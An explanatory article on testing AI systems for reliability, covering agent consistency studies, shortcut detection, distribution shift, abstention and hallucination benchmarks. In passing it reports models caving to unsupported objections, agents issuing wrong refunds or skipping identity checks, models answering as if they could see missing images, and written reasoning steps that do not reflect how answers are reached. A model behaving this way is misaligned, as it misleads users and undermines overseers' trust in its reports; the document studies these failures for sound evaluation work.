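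The researchers also asked 15 models to assess common climate misconceptions, then disputed the correct answers over several rounds. Accuracy fell by 30 to 35 points. Eight out of ten switches to a wrong answer came at the first mild objection, such as "I don't think that's right". Merely claiming to be a climate scientist or a sceptic had no effect on accuracy.

If a model changes a correct answer after one unsupported objection, that answer isn't much use to a user who doubts it. Testers who check for this should also object to wrong answers, because a model that never changed its answer would pass the test on correct answers but would also reject every valid correction.

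### Fifteen models as agents

Rabanser and colleagues combined repeats, paraphrases and several other tests in one study of 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models worked as agents on two benchmarks. The 165 GAIA tasks involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service, where the agent can change bookings and issue refunds. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because Cuadron and colleagues had found errors in the other 24.

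They took their framework from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where a good average doesn't excuse an unpredictable system. It has four dimensions and twelve metrics:

| Dimension | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome across runs; same mix of actions; same order of actions; similar cost and time |
| Robustness | Accuracy with tool faults; with changed data formats and tool interfaces; with paraphrased instructions |
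| Predictability | Calibration; discrimination; Brier score |
| Safety | Share of tasks without a rule violation; severity of the violations |

Each agent attempted every task five times. The experimenters set the temperature to zero where the model allowed it, but results still varied, for example because server load can affect how calculations are grouped and rounded. GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each instruction. In the fault tests, the experimenters injected errors with 20% probability into tool calls, logins and connections to other software. After an agent finished a task, they asked it how confident it was. A language model judged whether the agent had broken any rules.

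The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Over 24 months of releases it rose only slightly, with a moderate rise on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Predictability is measured as 1 minus the Brier score, which increases with accuracy as well as with better confidence scores. Greater accuracy alone should therefore have raised the overall score, which makes the small rise even less impressive.

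Outcome consistency was low for every model, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways and therefore vary more between runs. The agents tended to take similar kinds of action in each run, but in a different order.

Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, and Claude models did particularly well on both τ-bench and GAIA. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse than older ones. Better calibration is less useful to an operator than better discrimination, because a builder can often fix poor calibration afterwards but not poor discrimination.

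Rewording the instructions did more harm than tool faults. Most models remained nearly as accurate when tools failed or data formats changed, but they differed widely in how well they coped with reworded instructions. One likely reason is that a failed tool call usually returns an error message, so the agent can try again, while a misread instruction produces no message. The faults may also have been too easy to handle. The researchers say that their tests of changed environments covered only part of what agents meet in practice.

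Recent models broke fewer rules, and wrong charges or refunds were the most common violation. The overall score excludes safety because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% could still have a good average.

The study has several limits, most of which the researchers list. It used only two benchmarks, which cover a narrow sample of what agents do. Each model ran in a single scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions) per benchmark, and another scaffold might have changed the results. A language model judged rule violations. Setting the temperature to zero may overstate the consistency of agents that work best at a higher setting. The τ-bench results also come from only 26 tasks. At a success rate of 80%, the standard error from the choice of tasks alone is about 8 points, and repeating the same tasks doesn't reduce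 it, so small differences between models on τ-bench could easily be noise.

### Would a better model make this unnecessary?

Rabanser and colleagues discuss the objection that measuring reliability separately is redundant, because a sufficiently capable model will also be reliable. A model that is always right is consistent by definition, and it can correctly report 100% confidence every time. They accept this for a perfect model, but reply that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that researchers keep writing harder benchmarks. Until agents are perfect, two with the same accuracy can fail very differently, like the pair in the table above.

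At an average success rate of 80%, outcome consistency can be anywhere from 0.36 to 1. The minimum rises to 0.81 at 95% and 0.96 at 99%. So the objection becomes a good one at around 99%, at least for consistency. At 95%, an agent might still solve as few as 77% of tasks in all five runs, which is a serious problem for a company that processes the same kind of refund thousands of times. These figures don't cover reworded instructions, because an agent could reach 99% on one set of wordings and do much worse on another.

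A second objection is that consistency isn't always desirable. A brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would be of little use. The researchers agree, and suggest that users leave out or reweight any measures that don't suit their purpose. Consistency is more clearly desirable for factual questions and refund requests, but even there an agent may reach the right result by several routes, and it doesn't need to take the same one every time.

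### Changing the shortcut or the cause

Repeating a test can't expose a system that always relies on the wrong thing, because it gives the same answers each time. The tester has to change the suspected shortcut while keeping the true cause the same, or the reverse.

DeGrave and colleagues, for example, studied a Covid-19 detector whose training images with and without Covid came from different collections. An ordinary test set from those collections has the same flaw. The researchers exposed it by swapping the images' backgrounds.

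The full version of this test has four combinations. Here is how often three imaginary detectors might report Covid on each:

| Lungs | Background | Uses the lungs | Uses the background | Uses both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covid | Covid collection | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Healthy | Other collection | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Healthy | Covid collection | 5% | 95% | 50% |
| Covid | Other collection | 95% | 5% | 50% |

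The first two rows are the ordinary test, and all three detectors get the same excellent result. The other two rows tell them apart.

The program's answer should stay the same when only the background changes, and it should change when only the lungs change. Both checks are worth running because a program that always reports "healthy" would pass the first and fail the second.

Edited images can mislead the tester. Pasting lungs into another x-ray may leave visible seams, and a detector that has never seen seams might fail because of them. As a control, the tester can paste the lungs into a different background from the same collection. If accuracy falls just as much, the editing caused the drop, and the result is not evidence that the detector relies on shortcuts.

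A larger limit is that someone has to suspect a shortcut before they can test for it. Testing the four combinations would not reveal that a detector used, for example, the typeface of the hospital's label inside the lung area. Running the detector on images from hospitals not included in its training can reveal that something is wrong, but not what the problem is.

### Right answers from faulty reasoning

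The same test works on text. If a tester changes the names in a mathematical word problem, the answer should stay the same, but if the tester changes the numbers, it should usually change. The test is still useful for a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Reading those steps looks easier, but they may not show what the answer depends on.

Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes experiments suggesting that the steps a model writes may not be how it reaches a correct answer. Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University replaced a model's correct steps with wrong or irrelevant ones, and its performance on a formal reasoning task didn't fall. A model the group trained only on correct steps still sometimes wrote invalid steps before giving the correct solution. Researchers at Northeastern University and the University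 of California, Berkeley, estimated that 30% to 60% of the steps written by leading open models barely affected their answers to mathematical questions, and removing half of the steps barely reduced performance.

A model's answer may not depend on the steps it writes out, so checking whether those steps are valid can't prove whether a correct answer came from sound reasoning or luck. To test whether the answer depends on a particular step, a tester can corrupt that step, let the model continue, and see whether the answer changes. If it doesn't change, either the answer never depended on the step or the model corrected the error later. The text after the corrupted step may help show which.

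Some of this evidence may be out of date. Critics of reasoning models accept that results from smaller open models may not hold for the newest ones. Outsiders will find this hard to check, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish the raw steps. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that an earlier critique of reasoning models, by researchers at Apple, was wrong. He blamed its results on a training quirk that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have. He was talking about Apple's findings on harder problems, not the experiments on written steps.

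Bubeck also argues that what the models can do is more interesting than how they do it. That seems right for mathematical proofs, because a valid proof includes the reasons its conclusion is true. Once someone has checked the proof, it doesn't matter whether the model found it by luck. But when the answer is a single number, a model could get it right through sound reasoning, faulty reasoning or a guess.

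Full Fact found a case in which Gemini nearly gave a correct answer by luck. TRT Haber reports that Gemini was asked on 4 August how many migrants had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of 2026. It subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals from the running total of 14,526 and answered 12,210. The subtraction was correct, but the running total included 1 August, so the answer covered one day too many. If no boats had arrived that day, the same faulty method would have given the right figure. Asking again a week later, when the total would have included more of August, could have exposed the fault.

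An agent's log of tool calls is better evidence than its written reasoning, because the log records what the agent did. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline agent that changes a booking without verifying the caller's identity, because the caller volunteered a booking reference. The caller turns out to be the account holder, so the outcome is correct. Checking the log against the airline's required steps would reveal the missing verification after one run, without waiting for a caller to guess someone else's reference.

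## Testing under distribution shift and on edge cases

The airline agent that skips the identity check does no harm until a different kind of customer calls. Many systems likewise do well on their builders' test cases and fail when the cases change. Distribution shift can alter the inputs, the share of cases with each correct answer, or the correct answer for a given input, and a tester needs a plan for each.

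### Holding out whole groups

The plan starts with a list of what may change in use. For a program that looks for tumours in tissue slides, the list might include:

| What may change | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Source | A new hospital with a different scanner | Leave one hospital out of training and test on it |
| Population | More young patients | Report results for each age group |
| Time | The laboratory switches to another stain | Train on slides from before a certain date and test on later ones |
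| Answer mix | Routine screening, where few slides contain tumours | Recompute the results for a lower share of tumours |
| Format | Compressed image files | Compress the test slides and run them again |

Testers often pick test cases at random from all the available data, which hides most distribution shifts. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa et al., 2020) collects ten datasets that allow a stricter test. One has about 203,000 photographs from 323 wildlife cameras. If a tester picks photographs at random, nearly every camera appears in both the training set and the test set, and a model can learn that photographs of a particular clearing usually show deer. Testing only on cameras that are absent from the training set removes this advantage. On a measure that gives every species equal weight, a standard model scored 47 out of 100 on new photographs from familiar cameras, but 31 on photographs from new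 cameras.

A held-out hospital no longer counts as unseen once someone has used it to make a decision about the model. If a builder tries 20 versions and keeps the one that does best at that hospital, the result there is too favourable. Koh and colleagues therefore chose their settings on one set of unseen groups and took the final result from another. When there are only a few hospitals, the tester can leave out each one in turn and should publish every result, since an average could hide a very bad result at one hospital. The tumour dataset used by Koh and colleagues has about 456,000 examples, which provide strong evidence about the five hospitals they came from but only weak evidence about any other.

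### Finding the cause of a drop

These are some of the results for standard models:

| Task | Usual measure | Stricter measure |
|---|---|---|
| Finding tumours in tissue slides | 93% at the training hospitals | 70% at a new hospital |
| Detecting toxic online comments | 92% on average | 56% for the worst demographic group |
| Predicting star ratings from reviews | 72% on average | 54% for a reviewer at the 10th percentile |
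| Completing method and class names in code | 75% in familiar projects | 68% in new projects |

A model may do worse on new data because it copes badly with the change or because the new cases are harder. Koh and colleagues give the example of a model that counts heads of wheat, trained on European fields and tested on North American ones. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, and dense wheat is harder to count, so even a model trained on North American fields might do worse there than one trained on European fields does in Europe.

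To separate the effect of the shift from that of harder images, the tester trains a second model on a mixture that includes some of the new region's images, then tests both models on the remaining images from that region. For wheat, the second model scored 63% and the first 50%. Because both models were tested on the same images, the gap of 14 points (calculated before rounding) comes from the shift. The tumour figures in the table compare slides from different hospitals, so some of that 23-point drop could be due to harder slides.

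More data from the new region will help if the second model does well, but collecting it may be a waste of money if that model does badly too. Koh and colleagues found such a case in records of New York police stops, where the task was to predict whether a person stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon had one. Accuracy differed a lot between racial groups and between locations, but training models specifically on the groups with the lowest accuracy didn't narrow the gaps. The researchers suggest that the records for those groups were noisier, possibly because of biased policing.

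Some real shifts do little harm. Koh and colleagues also tested models on recognizing objects for self-driving cars in new locations, and on predicting ratings from reviews written in later years or about other kinds of product. Performance didn't drop much, so they left these datasets out of WILDS. The benchmark is therefore good evidence that shift can do serious harm, but it can't be used to estimate how often it does.

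Some changes cause harm only in combination. In a WILDS dataset of satellite images, accuracy at classifying land use differed between regions only when the images also came from later years than the training data. Testing regions and years separately would have missed this, so combinations likely to occur in use are worth testing.

### When the mix of answers changes

A detector's alarms become less trustworthy when positive cases are rarer, as with the medical test at the two clinics. Suppose a detector flags 90% of positive cases (its sensitivity), correctly passes 90% of negative ones (its specificity) and reports 90% confidence in every result. In the builder's test, half of the cases are positive and 90% of the alarms are right, which matches the reported confidence.

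In use, only one case in twenty is positive. Among 1,000 cases, the 50 positives produce 45 correct alarms and the 950 negatives produce 95 false ones. Only 45 of the 140 alarms, or 32%, are correct, even though the model hasn't changed and still assigns each one 90% confidence.

| Share of positive cases | Alarms that are right | "All clear" results that are right | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
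| 50% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 20% | 69% | 97% | 90% |
| 5% | 32% | 99.4% | 90% |
| 1% | 8% | 99.9% | 90% |

Neither accuracy nor expected calibration error (ECE) shows this. Every result has a confidence of 90%, and 90% of all results are right, so ECE is zero in every row. The tester has to check the alarms and the all-clears separately.

The table takes no new data, because the share of alarms that are right follows from the share of positive cases, π:

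share right = sensitivity × π / (sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π))

A builder who knows the new mix of cases can also correct the confidence. A confidence of 90% means odds of 9 to 1. The odds that a case is positive were 1 to 1 in the test but are 1 to 19 in use, so the builder divides the 9 to 1 odds by 19. That gives odds of 9 to 19, or a 32% chance that the alarm is right. A doctor should know this corrected figure, but might still want to follow up the alarm because a missed tumour does so much harm.

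This calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same, which they may not. Tumours found in routine screening, for example, tend to be smaller than those in patients with symptoms, so a detector may miss more of them. The calculation is a quick first test, but a labelled sample from the new setting is still worth having.

### Grading the severity

Some changes, such as blur, fog or background noise, come in degrees, so a tester can apply them to ordinary test cases in increasing amounts. Koh and colleagues describe ImageNet-C, a 2019 dataset of corrupted photographs by Hendrycks and Dietterich, as a well-known test of this kind. Each altered photograph keeps its original label, so the tester can compare results on the same image with and without the corruption.

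A system that handles artificial corruption may still fail on real changes. Koh and colleagues cite research in which adding blur to the training images helped with real blurry photographs. But they also cite models that could handle corrupted images but not a different dataset, and a method that improved robustness on a standard image dataset but consistently reduced it on satellite images. Graded corruption helps find where a system starts to fail, but it should only supplement tests on whole held-out groups.

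At each grade, the tester should report accuracy, calibration, coverage and selective risk, both overall and for the worst group. The answer threshold has to stay where the builder set it on ordinary data, since nobody will reset it each time fog comes in. Here are two imaginary systems with the same accuracy:

| Grade of fog | Accuracy if it answers everything | System A: coverage / selective risk | System B: coverage / selective risk |
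|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 90% / 4% | 90% / 4% |
| 3 | 70% | 60% / 6% | 88% / 25% |
| 5 | 40% | 15% / 8% | 85% / 60% |

Systems A and B look identical in clear weather. As fog thickens, System A answers less often, which makes it less useful, but the answers it does give remain fairly safe. System B keeps answering.

### Whether abstention still works

The research suggests that many real systems behave more like B. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compared image classifiers with a perfect ranking of the same answers. If a classifier is 80% accurate, a perfect ranking gives 100% accuracy at any coverage up to 80%, and 89% (80/90) at 90% coverage. If shift lowers the classifier's accuracy to 50%, its best possible accuracy at 70% coverage is 71% (50/70). Measuring the distance from this limit therefore accounts for the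 fall in accuracy.

The distance grew as the researchers corrupted images more severely. It also grew under a real-world shift, when the WILDS tumour slides used for testing came from a new hospital. Abstention removed a smaller share of the avoidable errors as errors became more common.

A classifier can fall far short of this limit even when its confidence is exactly right, though. Suppose that a thousand images are so blurred that nobody could tell a cat from a dog, and the classifier reports 50% confidence on each. It will be right about half the time, and no score could predict which answers are right. At 50% coverage, its accuracy will be about 50%, while a perfect ranking would be 100% accurate. The results at each grade should therefore include calibration, which would show that the classifier's confidence is correct.

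In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) added a simple classifier to each of 16 pretrained image models, half of them trained on satellite or aerial images. They then simulated cloud, sensor noise and motion blur at five levels of severity on four sets of images. Expected calibration error (ECE) averaged about 0.04 on clean images. Under the heaviest cloud it ranged from 0.32 to 0.82, and nearly all of the models were overconfident.

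Lehmann and colleagues tested abstention by dropping the 10% of answers with the lowest confidence and measuring how much accuracy improved. The gain shrank to about zero as the corruption became more severe. For four of the 16 models it became slightly negative, meaning the dropped answers were right more often than the rest.

Low accuracy partly explains why confidence scores seem to fail completely here. If only 15% of answers are right, dropping 10% of them raises accuracy to just 16.7%, even if every dropped answer is wrong. Excess area, the other measure reported, is more informative here. It is the area under the risk–coverage curve minus the smallest area possible at that accuracy, so 0 is perfect. The last two columns of this table are upper limits calculated from the average accuracy.

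| Condition | Accuracy | Excess area | Excess area of a useless score | Possible gain from dropping 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 84% | 0.038 | 0.15 | 9 points |
| Cloud, grade 3 | 34% | 0.187 | 0.37 | 4 points |
| Cloud, grade 5 | 15% | 0.201 | 0.28 | 2 points |

On a scale from 0% (perfect) to 100% (useless), the confidence scores were at about 25% on clean images, at least 50% at grade 3, and at least 70% at grade 5. Confidence therefore lost much of its value under cloud, though it may have kept some. But at 15% accuracy, a ranking slightly better than chance won't make the system usable.

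Milder shifts do less damage. Under motion blur, accuracy was still 66% at grade 3, and 13 of the 16 models had an ECE below 0.2. Lehmann and colleagues also mention EarthShift, which tests satellite models on real changes of region, sensor and period. Performance there fell by roughly 15 to 20 percent, far less than under their simulated cloud. In the question-answering experiment by Kamath and colleagues, half of the questions came from an unfamiliar dataset, but using BERT's own probabilities to decide when to abstain could still halve the error rate while answering 48% of the questions. It seems reasonable to expect abstention to help with moderate shifts, and to test how much it helps the system in question.

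Correcting a model's confidence scores on ordinary data may not help under distribution shift. Lehmann and colleagues fitted temperature scaling on clean images, as is usual. At grade 3 cloud, it left the average expected calibration error (ECE) of the models trained on satellite and aerial images almost unchanged, at 0.403 compared with 0.400 before. Another type of classifier was about half as overconfident under severe cloud, but its ECE on clean images was three times as high (0.108 against 0.036). Anyone who corrects confidence scores should retest them at every grade of shift and under ordinary conditions.

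Calibration on clean images is also an unreliable basis for choosing between models, because their ranking can change when images are corrupted. Kendall's τ is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. Between clean images and images under grade 3 cloud, τ was 0.07 for calibration and 0.39 for accuracy. No model was best under every corruption. Swin-Tiny had the best calibration under cloud from grade 2 upwards but was in the middle of the group under motion blur.

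### Finding edge cases

An edge case that occurs once in 10,000 inputs has only a 3% chance of appearing in a random sample of 300. Testers have to search for such cases deliberately, and they have four good places to look.

Incident logs contain the failures that users complained about, the answers that staff overruled and the near misses. Each one should become a small set of related tests. For the search assistant that blamed Airbus for the Ahmedabad crash, the set would include the same query with "Boeing", with no manufacturer, and with an older crash. Logs contain only what somebody noticed, and a confident error gives no warning, so logs are likely to miss many of these errors. It helps to have people check a random sample of confident answers as well.

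Testers can find rare combinations by listing ordinary conditions and combining them. Suppose a self-driving car may meet three kinds each of light, weather, road and road user. That makes 81 combinations, which may be too many to stage. But a well-chosen set of nine tests includes every pair, such as snow with a cyclist or night with a car park. Nine tests can't cover every set of three, so they could still miss a failure that occurs only with a cyclist in snow at night.

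Simulation is useful when a case is too rare or too dangerous to collect, such as a child running into the road. But the model may react to the simulation rather than to the emergency, so testers should simulate some ordinary scenes too. If the system does worse on those than on real ordinary scenes, testers can't tell whether its failures in simulated emergencies come from the emergency or the simulation. Success in a simulated emergency is also weak evidence that the system would handle a real one, because the simulated child does only what a programmer thought of.

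Experts know what goes wrong in their own work. A radiographer could list pacemakers, rotated images and films with the left and right labels swapped. It is best to ask several experts separately. If two of them name mostly different cases, there are probably many more that neither has named.

Test results should show accuracy on edge cases separately. If a test combines 200 edge cases with 1,000 ordinary ones, edge cases make up a sixth of the total, though they might be one in a thousand cases in use. The combined accuracy would not measure how well the system performs in ordinary use or on edge cases.

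### Questions with no answer

Most test sets contain only questions that have an answer, so they don't penalize a system for always answering. But users also ask questions that can't be answered as posed, such as when Boeing launched the A350 (an Airbus aircraft), what an unnamed colleague said in a meeting, or who will win an election next year. The system should correct the mistake, ask for the missing information or decline to answer.

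Each unanswerable question should be paired with a similar question that can be answered, such as "When did Airbus launch the A350?" Otherwise, a system that declined every question would get a perfect score. The tester then reports the shares of unanswerable and answerable questions that the system declined.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) includes results on AbstentionBench, Kirichenko and colleagues' set of underspecified, badly posed or unanswerable questions. The reasoning version of GPT-5 abstained on 53% of the questions where it should have, and the older o3 on 44%.

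### Missing inputs

A question with a missing input is a special case of a question with no answer. Testers can easily create one by deleting an attached image, cutting a document off halfway, leaving a field blank or making a search return nothing. These faults are common in real software, where an upload can fail without the user noticing.

OpenAI removed every image from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts in scientific papers, and counted how often a model answered as though it could see the chart. According to OpenAI's launch post for GPT-5, o3 gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time. The system card has the same result, rounded to 87%. GPT-5 did so 9% of the time, which looked like a problem nearly solved. OpenAI then divided the test by how strictly the prompt fixed the form of the answer, and the figures for the next two models were much worse:

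| Model | Not divided | Strict output format | Lenient output format |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 87% | | |
| GPT-5 (reasoning version) | 9% | | |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | | 34.3% | 34.1% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | | 88.8% | 54.0% |

OpenAI says some prompts demanded a specific format, such as only an integer, and GPT-5.2 followed that instruction instead of abstaining. This explains only part of the change, because the rate also rose by 20 points when the format was lenient. The rise from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 is harder to interpret because the prompts may have differed.

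All four models date from 2025 and OpenAI has released newer ones, so the figures are more useful for what they show about testing than as a measure of current models. One lesson is to test in the exact format that the product uses. If another program expects an integer, the system can't report that the image is missing, so the builder should add a way to do so, such as an agreed value for "no answer".

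Average performance in ordinary use can improve while performance on an edge case gets worse. OpenAI estimated how often its models misrepresented their knowledge or actions in ordinary ChatGPT conversations, and the rate fell from 7.7% for GPT-5.1 to 1.6% for GPT-5.2. But the rates rose in tests where an image was missing.

Test results also depend on whether the model was trained on similar cases. While training GPT-5, OpenAI disabled tools or removed important content from requests, and rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't do the task. When a browsing tool returned only errors, the rate of false answers fell from 61% for o3 to 11% for GPT-5. The improvement may well be real, but a builder should also test kinds of missing input that are unlikely to have been in the training, such as a chart with its axis labels erased.

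### How many cases are enough

A system that makes no errors on 300 test cases may still have a true error rate above zero. If the rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1% and n = 300, that is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the tester can claim with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below about 1%. In general, when a system makes no errors in n cases, the 95% upper limit on its error rate is approximately 3/n.

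| To show, with 95% confidence, an error rate below | Cases needed with no errors |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

A single error increases the number of test cases needed. With one error in 300 cases, the upper limit on the error rate is about 1.6%, and showing a rate below 1% would take around 470 cases in total, with no further errors.

The limit applies to each condition separately. If the 300 cases cover ten conditions with 30 cases each, a perfect result still allows an error rate of almost 10% in any one of them. Selective risk is measured only on the cases that the system answers, so at a coverage of 60%, the tester needs 500 cases to get 300 answers.

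The assumption that most often fails is that the test cases are independent. Three hundred frames from one video are closer to one independent case than to 300. If a test has ten images from each of 30 patients, and errors on the same patient have a correlation of 0.5, the 300 images provide about as much information as 55 independent ones. Even if the system made no errors on them, its true error rate could be as high as about 5%. If all of the cases come from one hospital, that limit applies only to that hospital, however many cases there are.

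### Changes nobody listed

Every test so far covers only changes that someone thought of. Holding out real hospitals or periods is a partial exception, because a new hospital differs from the others in many ways that nobody wrote down, but it includes only the differences that existed when the data was collected. Koh and colleagues mention two changes that affected medical data. A hospital's switch to another electronic records system lowered a model's performance, and a careful tester might have anticipated it. Covid-19 changed the mix of chest x-rays, which hardly anyone would have anticipated in 2018.

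Testers can use a log of incidents to estimate roughly how much is missing from a list of edge cases. Turing's method for estimating the chance that the next bird seen will be a new species also works for incidents. If a log has 60 incidents and 12 of them are the only one of their kind, the chance that the next incident will be of a new kind is about 12/60, or 20%. The estimate depends on how finely the tester divides incidents into kinds. It also assumes that conditions stay much the same, so builders can't use it to predict a pandemic, but they can use it to tell when their list is far from complete.

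After release, the system's own confidence is a poor way to detect such changes. Lehmann and colleagues concluded that it couldn't reveal the shift in their experiments, because the models stayed confident while they were wrong. They consider the models' internal activations more promising, but didn't test whether monitoring them would work. Labelling a small random sample of real cases every week is slower, but it can reveal changes nobody predicted, as long as the labellers can find out the right answers.

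## Reading published tests of language models

Buyers choosing between language models usually start from other people's test results, which can be hard to reconcile. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 models have a hallucination rate as low as about 1% on one test, while GPT-5 has a rate of 81% on another. The testers asked questions of very different difficulty and divided the errors by different totals, so a rate is of little use to anyone who doesn't know how the test works.

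### What AA-Omniscience counts

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that their company, Artificial Analysis, runs on new models as they come out. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software, science and the humanities. GPT-5 wrote them from authoritative sources, and an automated process removed questions that were ambiguous or too easy for existing models. Each question has one short answer. One asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place.

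The models work without web search or other tools. Their prompt asks for just the answer, and adds that admitting ignorance is better than getting the answer wrong. A second language model then grades each response. For the coal question, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct, "28.0" is wrong, and "I'm not certain" counts as not attempted. Artificial Analysis turns these grades into three figures:

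- accuracy = correct / all questions
- net score = 100 × (correct − wrong) / all questions
- hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly correct + not attempted)

The hallucination rate is easy to misread because its denominator leaves out every correct answer. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had an accuracy of 57%, the highest of any model at its launch, and a hallucination rate of 86%. The model failed to answer 43% of the questions correctly, and it gave a wrong answer to 86% of those, or about 37% of the whole test.

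Suppose two models each answer 100 questions, with no partly correct answers:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60 | 40 |
| Wrong | 20 | 6 |
| Declined | 20 | 54 |
| Net score | 40 | 34 |
| Hallucination rate | 50% | 10% |
| Wrong answers as a share of answers given | 25% | 13% |
| Wrong answers as a share of all questions | 20% | 6% |

Model A has the better net score, but model B has the better hallucination rate. The net score deducts 1 point for each error, so by the answer rule it suits users who want any answer that is more likely right than wrong. The two models tie at a penalty of about 1.4 points, which corresponds to an answer threshold of about 59%. B is better for users with a higher penalty.

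Artificial Analysis also combines its tests into an Intelligence Index. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on this test contributes up to 10 points of the index, and 1 minus the hallucination rate contributes up to 5. A would get 6 + 2.5 points and B would get 4 + 4.5, so they would tie at 8.5. A program that refused every question would get 5 points, slightly more than a model that answered everything and was right 49% of the time. The net score has a milder form of the same problem. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that refusing everything would have scored 0 and come fourth out of 36 models when the test launched. They suggest that a future version could deduct half a point per error, which would lower the implied threshold to one third.

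A model with a low hallucination rate can still be wrong in most of the answers it gives. In the 2025 results, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of 26% and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, had 81%. But Haiku's accuracy was only 16%, against 39% for GPT-5. These figures imply that Haiku gave about 22 wrong answers per 100 questions and GPT-5 about 49. Leaving partly correct answers aside, about 58% of Haiku's answers were wrong, and about 56% of GPT-5's. Haiku's users would see fewer wrong answers because it answered less often, but they would have no more reason than GPT-5's users to believe any particular answer.

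### The standings in November 2026

On 1 November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the leaderboard for the current version, had Gemini 4 Carbon in first place with a net score of 54. Claude Opus 5.5 had 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 had 46. Fable was the most accurate model, and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. (Carbon's was 11%.)

Any two of the three figures determine the third, so readers can compare Carbon and Fable in more detail. The values marked "about" were calculated from the other two figures.

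| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Net score | 54 | 46 |
| Accuracy | about 59% | 68% |
| Hallucination rate | 11% | about 69% |
| Wrong answers per 100 questions | about 5 | about 22 |
| Wrong answers as a share of answers given | about 7% | about 24% |

Per 100 questions, Fable gives about 9 more right answers than Carbon and 17 more wrong ones. It is the better choice only for someone who loses less than about half as much from a wrong answer as they gain from a right one, such as a writer who wants leads and will check them all. Argon's 4% also came with limited accuracy, which can't have been much above 48% because its net score was outside the top three.

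With 3,000 questions, the choice of questions alone gives each of these net scores a standard error of 1 to 1.5 points. Carbon's lead over Opus is probably real, but Opus's lead over Fable may not be.

The overall ranking may not hold in a buyer's field. In 2025 Claude 4.1 Opus led overall, but GPT-5.1 did best on business questions and Grok 4 did best on health and on science. The smaller Grok 4 Fast came 16th overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics. Every question is in English, and many of the sources come from the US, the UK and other English-speaking countries, so the results may not apply to other languages and places. Jackson and colleagues also warn that the questions may favour models from GPT-5's family, because GPT-5 wrote them.

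### Why version 1.1 scores can't be compared with version 1

Version 1.1 has half as many questions as the original. Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had made public, corrected some faulty ones, and added new ones. Most models score lower on the new version, though they haven't changed.

Suppose that 30 of model A's 100 questions were ones that nearly every model gets right. Removing them leaves 30 correct answers, 20 wrong and 20 declined. The net score falls from 40 to 14, even though the model's answers are the same. The hallucination rate stays at 50% because its denominator excludes correct answers.

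The real scores moved in both directions between versions. On 16 September 2026, the version 1 leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, listed GPT-6 Astra first with 44, followed by Fable 5.1 with 43. On the new version, Fable has 46 and Astra is outside the top three. Neither change is evidence that a model got better or worse, so tracking progress over time requires scores from a single version.

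Retiring the public questions guards against models that have seen the answers in training. For version 1.1, Artificial Analysis published a new sample of questions and compared 86 models' scores on the public and private questions, which differed by an average of 0.2 points. If models start doing much better on the public questions, their developers have probably trained them on those questions.

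The September leaderboard also listed a hallucination rate of 1% for MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. The rate is almost certainly low because the model often refused to answer. It means that 99% of the responses the model didn't get right were refusals or partly correct answers, and such a small model is unlikely to have given partly correct answers to thousands of expert questions. A program that always replied "I don't know" would score even better, at 0%. The rate can therefore mislead a buyer who doesn't also check the model's accuracy.

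### HalluHard and its citations

AA-Omniscience tests single facts from memory. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests longer answers, and every question includes an instruction to support factual claims with citations. The test has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns.

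To keep costs down, the researchers used 100 conversations in each of the first three subjects and sampled up to five claims per response. An automated judge looks for the cited source, reads its full text where possible, and checks whether the source exists as cited and whether it supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination, and the hallucination rate is the share of checkable claims that fail.

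Programming answers rarely cite anything, so the judge looks for packages and functions that don't exist, and the whole response fails if it contains even one. If a program has ten function calls and each has a 3% chance of being invented, the response has a 26% chance of failing. A 26% failure rate for programming is therefore not comparable with 26% for law, although the headline figure averages all four subjects.

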